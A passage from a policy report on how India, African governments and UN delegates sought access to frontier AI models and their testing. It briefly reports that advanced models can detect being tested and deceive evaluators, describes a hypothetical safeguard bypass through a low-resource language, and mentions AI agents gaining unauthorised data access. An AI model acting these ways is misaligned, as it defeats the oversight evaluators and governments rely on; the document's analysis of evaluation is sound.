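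Nobody has disclosed which Indian organisations received access. Anthropic declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), although the Financial Times identified several outside India, including Samsung, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Indian places went to banks, software exporters or public agencies, or whether the choice met the government's wish not to favour particular firms.

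Membership in Pax Silica does not explain who was chosen. India had belonged since February but had no company in the first group of partners. Canada was on the June list even though Pax Silica excludes it, an omission Bean mentions in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* among the criticisms of the initiative. Singapore and Israel, both founding signatories, were not on the list, though it was incomplete, since Anthropic spoke of more than 15 countries.

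### From access to reliable access

On 12 June, a US directive suspended foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. India then wanted assurance that Washington would not withdraw access overnight, as well as access itself. Krishnan raised this with Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state in charge of Pax Silica, during the group's second summit in Washington later that month. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he said afterwards, in Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout of Advanced AI*.

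Describing the American reply, Krishnan told one news agency that access would "not be an issue" for trusted partners. Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off* quotes him as saying that the Americans would not cut off access once they had provided it. That promise helps only countries that already have access to a model. Neither government published a text of the assurance, and Helberg publicly committed only to a "gradual, measured approach" to releasing the models.

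Without Pax Silica, India might not have had a regular meeting at which to complain. But the American side also used the coalition to defend the restrictions. When asked about them, a State Department representative said that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies were compatible, and that Pax Silica was "built exactly on that understanding", according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

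Access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July, but accounts differ on Mythos. Mint's *India tests open-source AI models to gauge cyber flaws as threats escalate* reported that the export restrictions ended that day, while Financial Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* reported that Washington kept them on Mythos 5 and limited the model to the original Glasswing partners. Krishnan's remarks on 13 July support the Financial Express account. Business Standard's *Access to Mythos a priority, but India using other AI models too* quoted him as saying that the American position was still that "there are export controls on products of this nature".

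If a government body received any of the places India was given in June, it is unclear why Krishnan was still negotiating for access in July, or why Mint reported that the government had no official licence for any Mythos model. The directive may have interrupted the arrangement, or the body may have been outside the IT ministry's control. The June places were also for Mythos Preview, whereas the Financial Express said the government was seeking the newer Mythos 5.

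Some Indians outside government objected to bargaining over each model separately. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told the Financial Express that India should ask for "allied-tier treatment", or at least for a transparent framework for trusted partners based on Pax Silica and similar agreements. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of AI&Beyond, warned that case-by-case approval could turn access into a bargaining tool. Both were talking about the right to use models, and the kind of clear rule they proposed could still leave India out of testing them.

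### The CERT-In sandbox

While the talks continued, CERT-In used the models it could get to look for weaknesses in widely used software and in the systems of large public-sector companies. It ran open-source models and others that officials did not name in a sandbox, a closed environment for examining software. The agency alerted the owners so that they could fix the flaws.

Krishnan called this a "dry run" for Mythos. CERT-In could work out secure procedures in advance and fix the flaws that weaker models could find, leaving the harder ones for Mythos. Mint reported that CERT-In had developed the platform over the six months to mid-July. Work therefore began around January, before Anthropic announced Mythos, so preparing for the model cannot have been the platform's original purpose.

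Krishnan put the substitute models at 60 to 70% of Mythos's capability. NDTV Profit's *Looking At Sandbox AI Model With 60-70% of Mythos Capabilities* describes this as a target for a domestic system that India was still building, but Krishnan's fuller remarks elsewhere make clear that CERT-In was already using existing models. He attributed the figure to what the agency "believe", and no published test supports it. It could mean that the models find 60 to 70% of the flaws Mythos finds, or that they score 60 to 70% as high on some benchmark.

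In the British institute's simulated network attack, the next best model completed on average 73% as many steps as Mythos Preview. The sandbox could reduce India's risk substantially, but that percentage does not show by how much. An attack that stops halfway has not taken over the network, and a defender who patches everything a weaker model finds may still be exposed to flaws that only the strongest model can exploit.

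### The wish to run Mythos inside India

Krishnan also said that using Mythos on at least some of the most sensitive code would require an "on-premises" system within India, meaning one that runs on machines at the user's own site. The government did not want to send that code to a cloud service abroad.

To run Mythos on Indian premises, Anthropic would have to place a copy of the model weights there. It could encrypt them or keep control of the hardware, but the weights would still be in another country, where thieves or the host government might try to extract them. In this respect, the request was riskier for Anthropic than letting evaluators send the model ordinary queries, even though India's purpose was purely defensive.

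By mid-August, Anthropic had met part of the demand for other models by processing requests on servers in India through Amazon's cloud business. Free Press Journal's *Claude Gets A Local Home In India* lists Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as the supported models, but not Mythos. Lakshmi T (2026) points out in *Explained* that the service runs on rented cloud capacity, so it keeps data in the country without giving the Indian government control of the machines.

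### CERT-In receives Mythos

In early November The Indian Express reported that CERT-In had recently received access to Mythos and was using it in small, controlled experiments to find software vulnerabilities. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* carries a similar account from IT ministry sources who spoke to the news agency PTI. Both reports rely on unnamed officials, and Anthropic did not immediately respond to The Indian Express. Neither report gives the start date, the version of Mythos or the terms of access.

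CERT-In limited the experiments to small datasets and did not let Mythos scan sensitive systems. "The cure should not be worse than the problem," the ministry sources said. The model was running on third-party servers, and the agency was reluctant to expose large amounts of government and infrastructure data to a system it had little control over.

Their caution is understandable, because a model that searches code for flaws has to receive the code, and its answers amount to a list of ways to break in. The Indian Express also cited a Financial Times report from June that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive cyber operations, though no Indian official has publicly given that as a reason for going slowly. CERT-In had other grounds for concern, as it had recently disclosed that AI agents had gained unauthorised access to data held by Indian firms.

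India thus got the model without the on-premises hosting that Krishnan had wanted, which makes the access less useful. CERT-In is least willing to expose the systems that most need checking, such as those behind power grids and payments, to a model on someone else's servers. By June the first Glasswing partners had reported more than 10,000 serious flaws. CERT-In has published no comparable figure, and its few small experiments would be too limited to produce a meaningful one.

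### Whether India asked to test models

CERT-In's experiments resemble an evaluation in some ways. Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public, and the ministry planned to learn about the model's abilities and risks before using it more widely. But CERT-In was deciding how far India should use Mythos, not advising the developer on whether to release it. There is also no sign that Anthropic switched off any safeguards for CERT-In, as developers have done for the British institute.

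India could have asked for evaluator access in June, when it knew that Washington was preparing to examine models before release. Krishnan told reporters that the Americans were considering an internal pre-release review, and on 30 June Indian government sources described an American approval process and planned restrictions, according to *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). In his public remarks, Krishnan asked what worried the Americans and how India could be sure of its supply, but he did not ask for Indian experts to take part in the review or for India to see the results.

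Krishnan's view of regulation may explain why. He said in the same conversation that it was "still time for innovation" and too early to regulate AI, though India would not hesitate if the time came. A government that does not plan to restrict models has less use for early test results than one that does, although it could still use them to warn its banks. In April, an unnamed official complained to The Economic Times that companies might release similar models "without advance notice". He proposed that the government build its own capacity, and the newspaper did not report any request that developers give notice.

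India may have privately asked to test Mythos as well as use it. Helberg called the talks "very sensitive national security discussions". But Indian officials spoke openly and often about wanting to use the model, so it would be odd for them to keep quiet about wanting to test it, unless they thought the request would hurt their chances of getting it.

No official has publicly asked for a seat in the Network either. The calls for India to help define AI safety came mainly from commentators. The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (1 October 2026) warned that if India waited, other countries would decide what AI safety meant for the developing world. This is an argument for giving India a say in defining AI safety, and it would still apply if every Indian bank had access to Mythos.

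The government's position may be changing. In November the IT ministry was preparing a consultation paper on AI regulation that would cover AI safety. If India decides to regulate, it will have a stronger reason to find out what a model can do before Indians start using it, and asking to take part in testing would make more sense than it would have in June.

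## What African governments and researchers ask for

In Africa's two main agreements on AI, governments agreed to assess the AI systems that people in Africa use and to seek more say over global rules, but they did not demand to test frontier models before release. African researchers have proposed a continental safety institute that could evaluate frontier models. They also argue that frontier tests miss much of the harm AI does in Africa. If they are right, Africa would gain less from joining those tests than from having the means to run different ones.

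### The African Union's strategy

The fuller of the two agreements is the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the Executive Council of the African Union (AU) adopted in Accra in July 2024. It covers 2025 to 2030, and the AU's 55 member states are responsible for carrying it out through their own national strategies.

Most of its fifteen areas of action concern the spread of AI in fields such as farming, health and education, and the data, computers and skills this requires. One covers technical standards for safety and security, and another covers African participation in global AI governance.

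The AU strategy explains "safe and secure" mainly as protecting AI systems from intruders and data breaches. Frontier testers are more concerned with what a model could help an intruder do. The strategy includes that danger in a list of threats from generative AI, such as cyberattacks and risks to critical infrastructure, but it cites a British government paper for the list, so the AU was already relying on another government's evidence about the dangers that frontier tests measure.

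The strategy's own evaluation plans mostly cover systems in use, through measures that don't require access to unreleased models. It recommends impact assessments, which examine how a system affects people in a particular society, partly by consulting them. Governments would keep public registers of the AI systems in use, with a record of incidents and a way to complain. They would also reward citizens who find biases and serious faults, for example through red-teaming, in which people attack a system to expose its weaknesses.

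The proposal closest to pre-deployment testing is an independent regional AI Ethics Board. The board would review applications from research groups that want to develop new large-scale AI systems with significant potential effects on African societies. In theory, this review would come earlier than a British test, because the board would consider a system before anyone had built it. But reading an application is different from testing a model, and the strategy gives the board no way to make a company in California apply.

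The AU also planned to designate a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, hold an annual conference on the subject and set up an expert group on AI and peace. The centre would analyse risks to African political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure. The AU planned to designate its centres of excellence in 2025 and 2026. It has since appointed the expert group, but researchers found no dedicated safety centre on the continent in 2025, and others were still arguing for one in July 2026.

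The AU asks in general terms for African countries to contribute more to global governance decisions that could affect millions of Africans. It also wants the AU Commission to lead Africa's part in debates that include the "existential risks of AI". The strategy attributes Africa's weak presence partly to rich countries hosting most of the forums. It also cites travel costs, a lack of information about meetings, a shortage of expertise and the loss of African experts to other countries. African governments could address several of these obstacles on their own, but not a developer's refusal to share a model.

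### The Africa Declaration and its signatories

The second agreement came from a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, on 4 April 2025. Its text, reproduced in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is mainly an economic programme. The signatories promised a $60 billion fund for African AI, shared computing centres, open datasets and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI.

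The declaration has less on evaluation than the strategy. Its preamble refers to the outcomes of the AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, where governments discussed frontier testing, but its commitments do not mention testing, safety institutes or the Network. The signatories endorsed a scientific panel of African experts to promote research on AI's risks and effects in Africa. The panel could gather evidence about released models, but the declaration does not give it access to unreleased ones. The signatories also supported sharing advice on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

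Accounts differ on how many governments signed. Matata, in *Africa's journey toward ethical AI adoption*, reports that all 55 AU member states endorsed the declaration. The NUS Centre for International Law's *CIL Newsletter April 2025* (2025) gives 54 signatories: 52 countries, the AU and Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development on the continent. The published list supports the count of 52 countries, since it does not include the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania or the Sahrawi Republic, which are AU members. Support from 52 governments is still broad, and the declaration, which does not include frontier testing, is good evidence of what African ministers could agree on in 2025.

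### The Africa AI Council and the AU in 2026

The declaration also endorsed an Africa AI Council, which Smart Africa's board established in November 2025. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, chairs the board, and 42 African heads of state sit on it, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). The council's five areas of work are computing, data, skills, commercial uses and governance policy, according to CIO Africa's *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council*.

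Governance policy could include testing, but the Africa AI Council has no power to test anything itself. Its mandate is to make recommendations (The Herald, *Smart Africa's board unveils inaugural AI council*). It first met on 24 January 2026 (MEA Tech Watch, *Zerrouki appointed member of Africa AI Council*, 2026) and had met in person by early March (Wolfenden, *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting*, 2026).

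The AU itself has publicly emphasized growth. After a meeting in Addis Ababa in May 2025 with participants from more than 40 African countries, it called for investment, inclusion and innovation in a press release, *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025). On 7 September 2026 the AU Commission gathered African ambassadors in Geneva to coordinate their position in international negotiations on AI. It signed an agreement with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, the same day, according to iAfrica's *Africa's AI Push Needs Authority Limits for Autonomous Agents*. The meeting suggests that the AU wants Africa to negotiate as a bloc, but it is not evidence that frontier testing was among the bloc's aims.

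### South Africa and Kenya back mandatory testing

President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa went further than the AU that month. At a summit of BRICS, a group of large developing countries that includes China and India, he proposed an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI. ITWeb's *Ramaphosa warns against 'reckless' AI approach* reports that he cited the developers' own warnings about cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and systems that people might be unable to control. He compared outside checks on AI with those in aviation, medicines and nuclear power. He also wanted companies to report serious incidents and developing countries to invest in their own AI capacity.

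Ramaphosa's proposal is for evaluator access, or something close to it, since it is hard to evaluate a model independently without access to it. BRICS would be an awkward evaluator. Its members could examine Chinese models if Beijing agreed, and open-weight models from anywhere, but they have no authority over unreleased American models. Washington would also have to accept a tester whose members include China and Iran.

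On 21 September, the leaders of South Africa and Kenya were among more than 20 who signed a joint statement on frontier models that Finland and Norway drew up. The signatories asked developers for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators to have enough access to judge the risks, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They also wanted countries in different regions to have "trusted evaluation capabilities". The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

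This is the clearest evidence that African heads of government want frontier models tested before release. It is weaker evidence that they want their own officials to do the testing, because an "independent evaluator" could be a company in London. The request for evaluation capability in every region comes closer to asking for that, but a region could have the capability without any right to test unreleased models.

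### The proposed African safety institute

African researchers have been more specific about who should evaluate models. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by 25 researchers and practitioners, proposed a five-part plan centred on human rights. It called for a safety institute for the continent, public education about AI, an annual AU forum on safety, and an early warning system for threats such as deepfakes. The warning system would come with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages, and the forum would also bargain with technology companies on Africa's behalf.

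The Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries, found evidence of work on safety, accuracy and reliability in only 11 of the 41 African countries it covered. Kenya was the only African country with evidence in all three of the survey's categories: government frameworks, government actions and the work of non-state groups. The survey's data ended in November 2023, the month the UK AI Safety Institute opened, so the figures show how little earlier work most African governments had to build on, but not how they responded to frontier testing.

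The institute would test models developed in Africa, study large-scale risks on the continent, help governments regulate, and present African priorities in international discussions. Segun and colleagues want it to obtain advanced computing power to run automated evaluations of frontier models, which they describe as a core part of many safety institutes' work. According to figures they cite, Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and about 2% of its data centres.

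Computing power would let the institute test open-weight models thoroughly on its own machines, but it would help less with models whose developers keep the weights private. The white paper contains no request that developers hand over models before release, and it does not explain how an African institute would persuade them to.

### Orembo's argument from deployment risk

Liz Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and serves on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) argues that the safety institutes test only for model risk, which is harm from what a model can do, such as deceiving people or helping to make a weapon. Many of the harms Africans experience come instead from deployment risk, which depends on how a system behaves in a particular society, language or institution.

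Her examples are mostly mundane. A lender's scoring system may shut out informal workers, and an automated welfare system may leave people with nowhere to appeal. A government may introduce a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot realistically refuse. A medical translation tool may fail in a language nobody tested it in. She calls such harms existential because they build up slowly in places where public institutions can do little to prevent or repair them.

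A model can pass every frontier evaluation in London and still cause harm in Nairobi, because the people and institutions around it are different. Orembo cites a case from the preliminary report of the UN's scientific panel on AI, in which machines translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Frontier tests seldom include the languages concerned, so they rarely catch such mistakes.

Weak institutions also make the usual remedies less effective. Orembo argues that disclosure has consequences when journalists read a company's transparency report, regulators act on it and courts hear the resulting claims. In a country without these institutions, a developer could publish the same report and face no pressure to change its behaviour.

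The iAfrica article on AI agents supports her with a different argument. Its author, who advises organisations on adopting AI, argues that a weaker model with broad permissions can be more dangerous in practice than a stronger one in a secure sandbox. A government department decides which records an agent may alter and which payments it may make, and a developer's tests before release cannot establish whether the department chose well.

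Orembo's examples differ in how much laboratory testing could reveal. Testers who spoke the right languages could have caught the translation error before release, so adding those languages to existing tests would address part of the problem. No test of a model could reveal that a welfare office has no appeals process, because the fault lies with the office. Many credit-scoring systems use no frontier model, so a frontier safety institute would have no reason to examine them.

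This is why Orembo wants African institutions to produce their own evidence of how imported systems behave, as well as take part in existing tests. To study a failing translation tool, researchers need to know the patients' languages, have clinical knowledge and get records from the hospitals that use it. A place in a British test of an unreleased model would provide none of these. An African government has legal authority over its own hospitals, lenders and welfare offices, and could begin such studies without the consent of Anthropic or the White House.

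Evidence from a hospital, however, arrives after patients have used the system, whereas a test before release can prevent the harm. Orembo therefore also wants Africa to have a say through the inclusion of its languages and settings in international safety benchmarks, and of African evidence in future scientific assessments. Within Africa, she proposes a regional institute working through the AU, since a separate institute in each of 54 countries would be unrealistic. Civil society groups would have a central part in it because they often learn of harm before officials do.

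### Kenya's record in the Network

Kenya, the Network's only African member, already has the kind of seat that Orembo considers insufficient. Segun and colleagues see its membership as progress that a continental institute could build on.

It is harder to establish what Kenya has done with its seat since then. Orembo describes Kenya's participation as an encouraging first step. She also credits the country's Communications Authority with setting up a regulatory sandbox to supervise new AI applications. The sandbox deals with deployment risk, which she thinks the safety institutes neglect, but she does not suggest that it came out of the Network. Kenya's good result in the Global Index cannot have come from membership, because the survey ended a year before the Network began.

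Orembo writes that Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems, contribute benchmarks and carry out independent tests. Orembo advises on Kenya's AI policy, so this is fairly strong evidence that the country's capacity was limited in mid-2026. Kenya may still have been active in the Network, since a member can supply language experts or help plan a joint test without being able to run one alone. Neither Orembo nor Segun and colleagues set out to review the Network's joint exercises.

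Orembo is probably too optimistic about what membership of the Network offers. She writes that countries outside it miss the chance to test foreign systems, but membership has given Kenya a voice but not evaluator access. Kenya could still use that voice to help bring Swahili into other institutes' tests.

### Dangerous capabilities reach Africa too

One reply to Orembo is that a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would affect Africa too. A pathogen made with a model's help could spread anywhere, and African governments would have fewer hospitals and vaccines to respond with. Orembo accepts that these dangers deserve serious attention, and Ramaphosa's speech shows that at least one African government already worries about them.

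In their white paper, Segun and colleagues argue that some kinds of misuse are likely to hit Africa particularly hard. AI tools can find weaknesses in government websites that are already poorly protected, and criminals have used deepfakes to impersonate relatives in mobile-money scams in Ghana. Kenya recorded about 840 million cyber threats in the last three months of 2024, although such totals usually count detected attempts and are a poor guide to damage. Segun and colleagues also warn that armed groups such as Boko Haram and al-Shabaab could use open-source models for propaganda or to conceal their identities.

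These dangers are a strong reason for somebody to test frontier models, but a weaker reason for African governments to do it themselves. If the British institute finds that a model helps people make weapons and the developer repairs the safeguard, Africans are safer even though their governments took no part. However, they depend on the institute to look for the right things and on the developer to act, and a government that does not learn the results cannot prepare for a danger that the developer fails to fix.

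The distinction between model risk and deployment risk also becomes less clear in cybersecurity. In the British tests of April 2026, Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network that had no active defenders. That result is more alarming for a country whose ministries and banks run old software than for one with well-defended systems, and a government needs local knowledge to tell how exposed its own networks are.

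If a model refused a request in English for instructions on making a weapon but complied when asked in Hausa, the weakness would endanger people everywhere, and finding it would take a Hausa speaker.

### Whether the two aims compete for staff

African governments could pursue both frontier testing and evidence from deployment, but they have few people to do either. The African Union lists a shortage of AI skills among the main obstacles to using AI on the continent, and notes that African countries struggle to keep specialists whom employers elsewhere also want. Segun and colleagues add that experts living abroad, universities and civil society groups do much of Africa's safety research. Neither source gives a figure for how many people could evaluate a frontier model, so the size of the shortage is a matter of judgement.

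The two kinds of work need partly different people. Tests for biological or cyber dangers require specialists in those fields, often with security clearance. A study of a welfare system needs lawyers, statisticians and people who know the communities concerned, and a language test needs native speakers. Few of the people needed for these studies and language tests would otherwise be testing models for biological dangers.

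Both need engineers who can design a reliable test, run it on a large model and recognise when the result is misleading. These engineers are probably the scarcest staff, and a small institute that assigned all of them to frontier models would have none left to check a hospital's translation tool. Computing budgets and senior officials' attention are similarly limited.

Some projects would serve both aims. The benchmarks in 25 languages that Segun and colleagues propose could include both questions about medicines and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and the same engineers could run both sets on released models. An institute that started with this work could produce useful results without a developer's cooperation, while one that hired mainly for pre-release tests might have no model for its skilled staff to test.

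## What was asked for at the United Nations

In July 2026 the United Nations held its first meeting on AI governance open to all member states. Developing countries mostly asked for money, computing power, training and a role in writing standards. Some also wanted a share of the information that testing produces. Few speakers mentioned unreleased models. One of the clearest calls to evaluate models before release came from France, which is already a member of the Network.

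### The Panel and the Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set the terms for two new bodies in resolution 79/325. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research on AI's abilities, benefits and risks. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. The Panel leaves policy to governments, and its first report makes no specific recommendations.

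The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments discuss such findings with companies, researchers and civil society. It takes place once a year for up to two days, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* summarises its mandate as discussing international cooperation and sharing best practices and lessons learned. The Dialogue covers only civilian AI.

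Neither body can require a developer to give testers access to a model, or a government to share its test results. Creating a UN agency with inspection powers would require a treaty, and the Dialogue's mandate is limited to discussion. A country can leave the Dialogue with a promise of help or wording to cite in later talks.

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, counts more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and 163 country delegations. The higher figures may include people who registered but did not attend. Governments and other groups submitted more than 1,500 written contributions beforehand.

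Each country that attended had only three minutes to speak, and each group of countries had five, after which the microphone cut off. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a transcript of the session on safety, records a speaker reading a statement for Geetha Raju, an Indian researcher who could not get a visa in time to attend. The UN produces these transcripts by speech recognition and does not treat them as official records, so the exact wording of the speeches is uncertain.

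### What the Panel reported about testing

Ressa told the ministers that most of their countries could not yet test, audit or govern AI systems on their own terms. She called this "a structural fact" and not a failure of will, according to *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' transcript of the opening session.

One of Ressa's examples was a frontier model that had recently found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. The description fits Mythos Preview. Ressa said nobody in the room could say for certain whether people would use this ability more to repair software or to attack it. Most of the governments she was addressing had no way to use the model to investigate this.

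The Panel also criticised how the countries and companies at the frontier test models. Its working group on the science of AI found that safety checks depend on developers' goodwill and on what they choose to show, and that there is too little rigorous outside auditing. Models have memorised the answers to public tests, and advanced ones can detect that they are being tested and deceive the tester. A government newly admitted to testing would face the same difficulties, as the British institute did when it could not rule out that Astra had recognised a simulation.

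Another working group reported that AI's risks fall disproportionately on the Global South, because countries there depend heavily on foreign software and have less capacity to limit the damage. They also have large gaps in local data, which makes it hard to predict how a model will fail. These are good reasons to expect more harm, but little of that harm has been measured. One Panel member said the Panel lacked evidence from the Global South, and another said the populations most exposed to AI manipulation were the least studied. The finding therefore supports more research in those countries at least as strongly as it supports giving their governments any particular kind of access.

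Bilge Demirköz, a member of the Panel, told the safety session that developing countries rely on systems they cannot inspect, audit or adapt to their own cultures. She wanted evaluators to examine whole systems, including the tools a model uses and the people who use it. Such testing would better reflect the deployment risks that African researchers have described.

The Panel wrote its report in about six weeks and included only what all 40 members could accept. Ressa described it as the floor of their concern, not the ceiling. The lack of a recommendation on foreign testers is therefore weak evidence of what individual members think.

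### The count of 118 absent countries

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science and technology minister, co-chaired the session on safety. She told participants that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, were not meaningfully engaged in the main international discussions of AI governance, a number she attributed to the preliminary scientific assessment.

The UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The body checked which of the UN's 193 members had taken part in seven initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none.

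That method counts participation in diplomatic initiatives, which is a poor guide to who can test a model. India, Brazil and Kenya are not among the 118 because they endorsed the Bletchley declaration, but none of them is publicly known to have tested an American model before release. A country could also leave the list by signing a declaration that gave it no access to models.

The count also predates both the New Delhi summit of February 2026 and the Dialogue. An updated count that included either would probably show fewer absent countries, without any country having gained more access to unreleased models.

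### Who decides what counts as safe

Bogantes Zamora's main argument was about where evidence of risk comes from. By her figures, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. The United States also had about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%.

"Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence," she said. The countries and companies that have the computers can run the tests, so they have more influence over which risks testers measure, which benchmarks they accept, which languages they include, and which institutions others trust to certify that a model is safe. This claim is more about influence than access. A Costa Rican official could watch a test in London and still have no say in whether it covered Costa Rican Spanish or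 an Indigenous language.

She proposed that, before the 2027 Dialogue, countries agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and methods for evaluating models in several languages. In the longer run, she wanted countries to recognise one another's tests, audits and certificates.

Recognising foreign tests would help a government that cannot run its own, since it could rely on a British result instead of asking the developer for access. But recognition could strengthen the concentration she criticised, because countries with good laboratories would issue the certificates and the others would accept them. Whether Costa Rica gained influence would depend on the earlier step, in which countries agree on what a test must include.

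Other developing countries made the same demand in more general terms. Brazil's delegate, Eugênio Garcia, said they should be full participants in shaping the rules, not merely "rule takers". He also supported independent audits, but opposed any common system that would limit a state's right to regulate as it chose. In the plenary, Tanzania asked for an equal voice in global standards, and Kenya asked for meaningful participation in setting them. Kenya already has such a voice in the Network, though its minister did not mention the Network before his time ran out.

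South Africa's delegate spoke mainly about a different problem, the overlap and conflict between countries' AI rules. The delegate credited three efforts with helping to establish a shared baseline for safety: the OECD's principles, the EU's AI Act and the Hiroshima process, a set of commitments that began in the G7 group of rich democracies. This position was milder than the one President Ramaphosa took at the BRICS summit in September.

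Britain's minister, Seema Malhotra, presented the Network as part of the answer, referring in the UN transcript to a "growing network" of institutes that work together on evaluation. The cooperation may be growing, but the Network's publicly known membership has stayed at ten since 2024. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profit groups, wanted the UN's work linked to the Network. She also said a safety standard set by a few was neither accountable nor safe.

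Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, proposed steps governments could take without waiting to be included in pre-deployment testing. She argued that the power of AI lies in evaluating it, because evaluators define good performance. She advised each country to set up an independent evaluation body, adapt international standards to its own region and needs, and refuse public contracts to companies whose systems did not pass. A government could set this contract condition through its own purchasing rules. The condition would have the most effect where the state is a large customer, and would not apply to the models people use privately.

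### Capacity, money and test data

The Group of 77 (2026) asked for help on a larger scale. In a statement that Uruguay delivered for it and China, the group called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It wanted lasting support for universities, research centres and regulators, along with technology transfer, and voluntary funding to pay for both. It also wanted the Dialogue to produce partnerships, and UN agencies to coordinate better.

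The full statement contains no request to test models or to receive test results. The Group wants developing countries to be able to govern AI as well as use it, which could include evaluating it. But it proposes to judge the Dialogue by whether more of these countries gain knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. The South Centre, an intergovernmental policy institute of developing countries, also puts development first in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It warns that developing countries may become dependent on foreign systems trained on their own national data, and argues that a handful of large economies cannot decide alone how AI is governed.

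One practical reason to ask for capacity first is that a government with nobody who can design a reliable test would gain little from permission to run one. According to eTrade for all, Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, a research group in Goa, called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed divides in AI. The same source reports that developing countries need help with evaluations, procurement standards and incident reporting.

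But capacity alone would not bring evaluator access, as the position of Japan, Canada and Australia suggests. If the Group of 77 got everything it asked for in its statement, its members would be better able to test released and open-weight models, but they would still need the developers' consent, and probably the US government's, to test models before release.

More than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported network to build AI capacity, and Secretary-General António Guterres was about to send the General Assembly his recommendations for a global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing. He called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" compared with the nearly half a trillion dollars that private investors had put into AI infrastructure the year before.

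A smaller coalition, the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, made a more specific request about testing. Zambia, which leads the group with China, spoke on its behalf. According to the United Nations transcript, the group asked countries to share "risk assessment tools and safety testing data", both among developing countries and between rich and poor ones. This is a request for results access, as that term is used for the other cases.

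Zambia's ambassador did not specify what "safety testing data" should include or say whether governments should receive it before a model's release, when a warning would be most useful. The kind of data matters because a record of the prompts that got past a model's safeguards would be more informative than a score, but could also serve as instructions for misuse. The American and British institutes would be unlikely to share such a record with a group that China helps to lead.

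Cambodia wanted regulators to exchange information about new AI capabilities and products and to cooperate on monitoring incidents. An adviser from the United Arab Emirates said that when an AI system fails dangerously in one country, regulators elsewhere have no reliable channel for learning about it before the same failure happens again. Such a channel would be useful even to governments that never test a model, but they would receive warnings only after something had gone wrong unless it also included test results.

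### China's appeal to developing countries

In Geneva, China presented itself as a supplier of AI technology to countries that lacked it. Its industry minister said that every country, whatever its size or social system, had an equal right to develop AI and benefit from it. He promised to help other countries, especially in the Global South, through the Group of Friends, and said that the Chinese open-source models DeepSeek and Qwen had made AI cheaper to adopt.

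Foreign governments can test open-weight models like these without asking the developer, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. A poorer country would need enough computing power to do the same, which is one reason requests for computers also matter for testing.

Open weights do not replace testing before release, though. If Kenya found a dangerous ability in a newly published model, anyone who wanted to misuse it could already have a copy that the developer could not take back. The minister did not offer foreign governments access to Chinese models before publication. China could propose sharing the security assessments that some providers file with Beijing, which would not require American permission, but neither the minister nor Zambia's ambassador mentioned the idea.

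China has also been building forums to discuss AI outside American control. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its provisional seat. The minister invited the Geneva delegates to a conference and a high-level meeting on AI governance in Shanghai ten days after the Dialogue. President Xi Jinping gave the keynote address, and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*.

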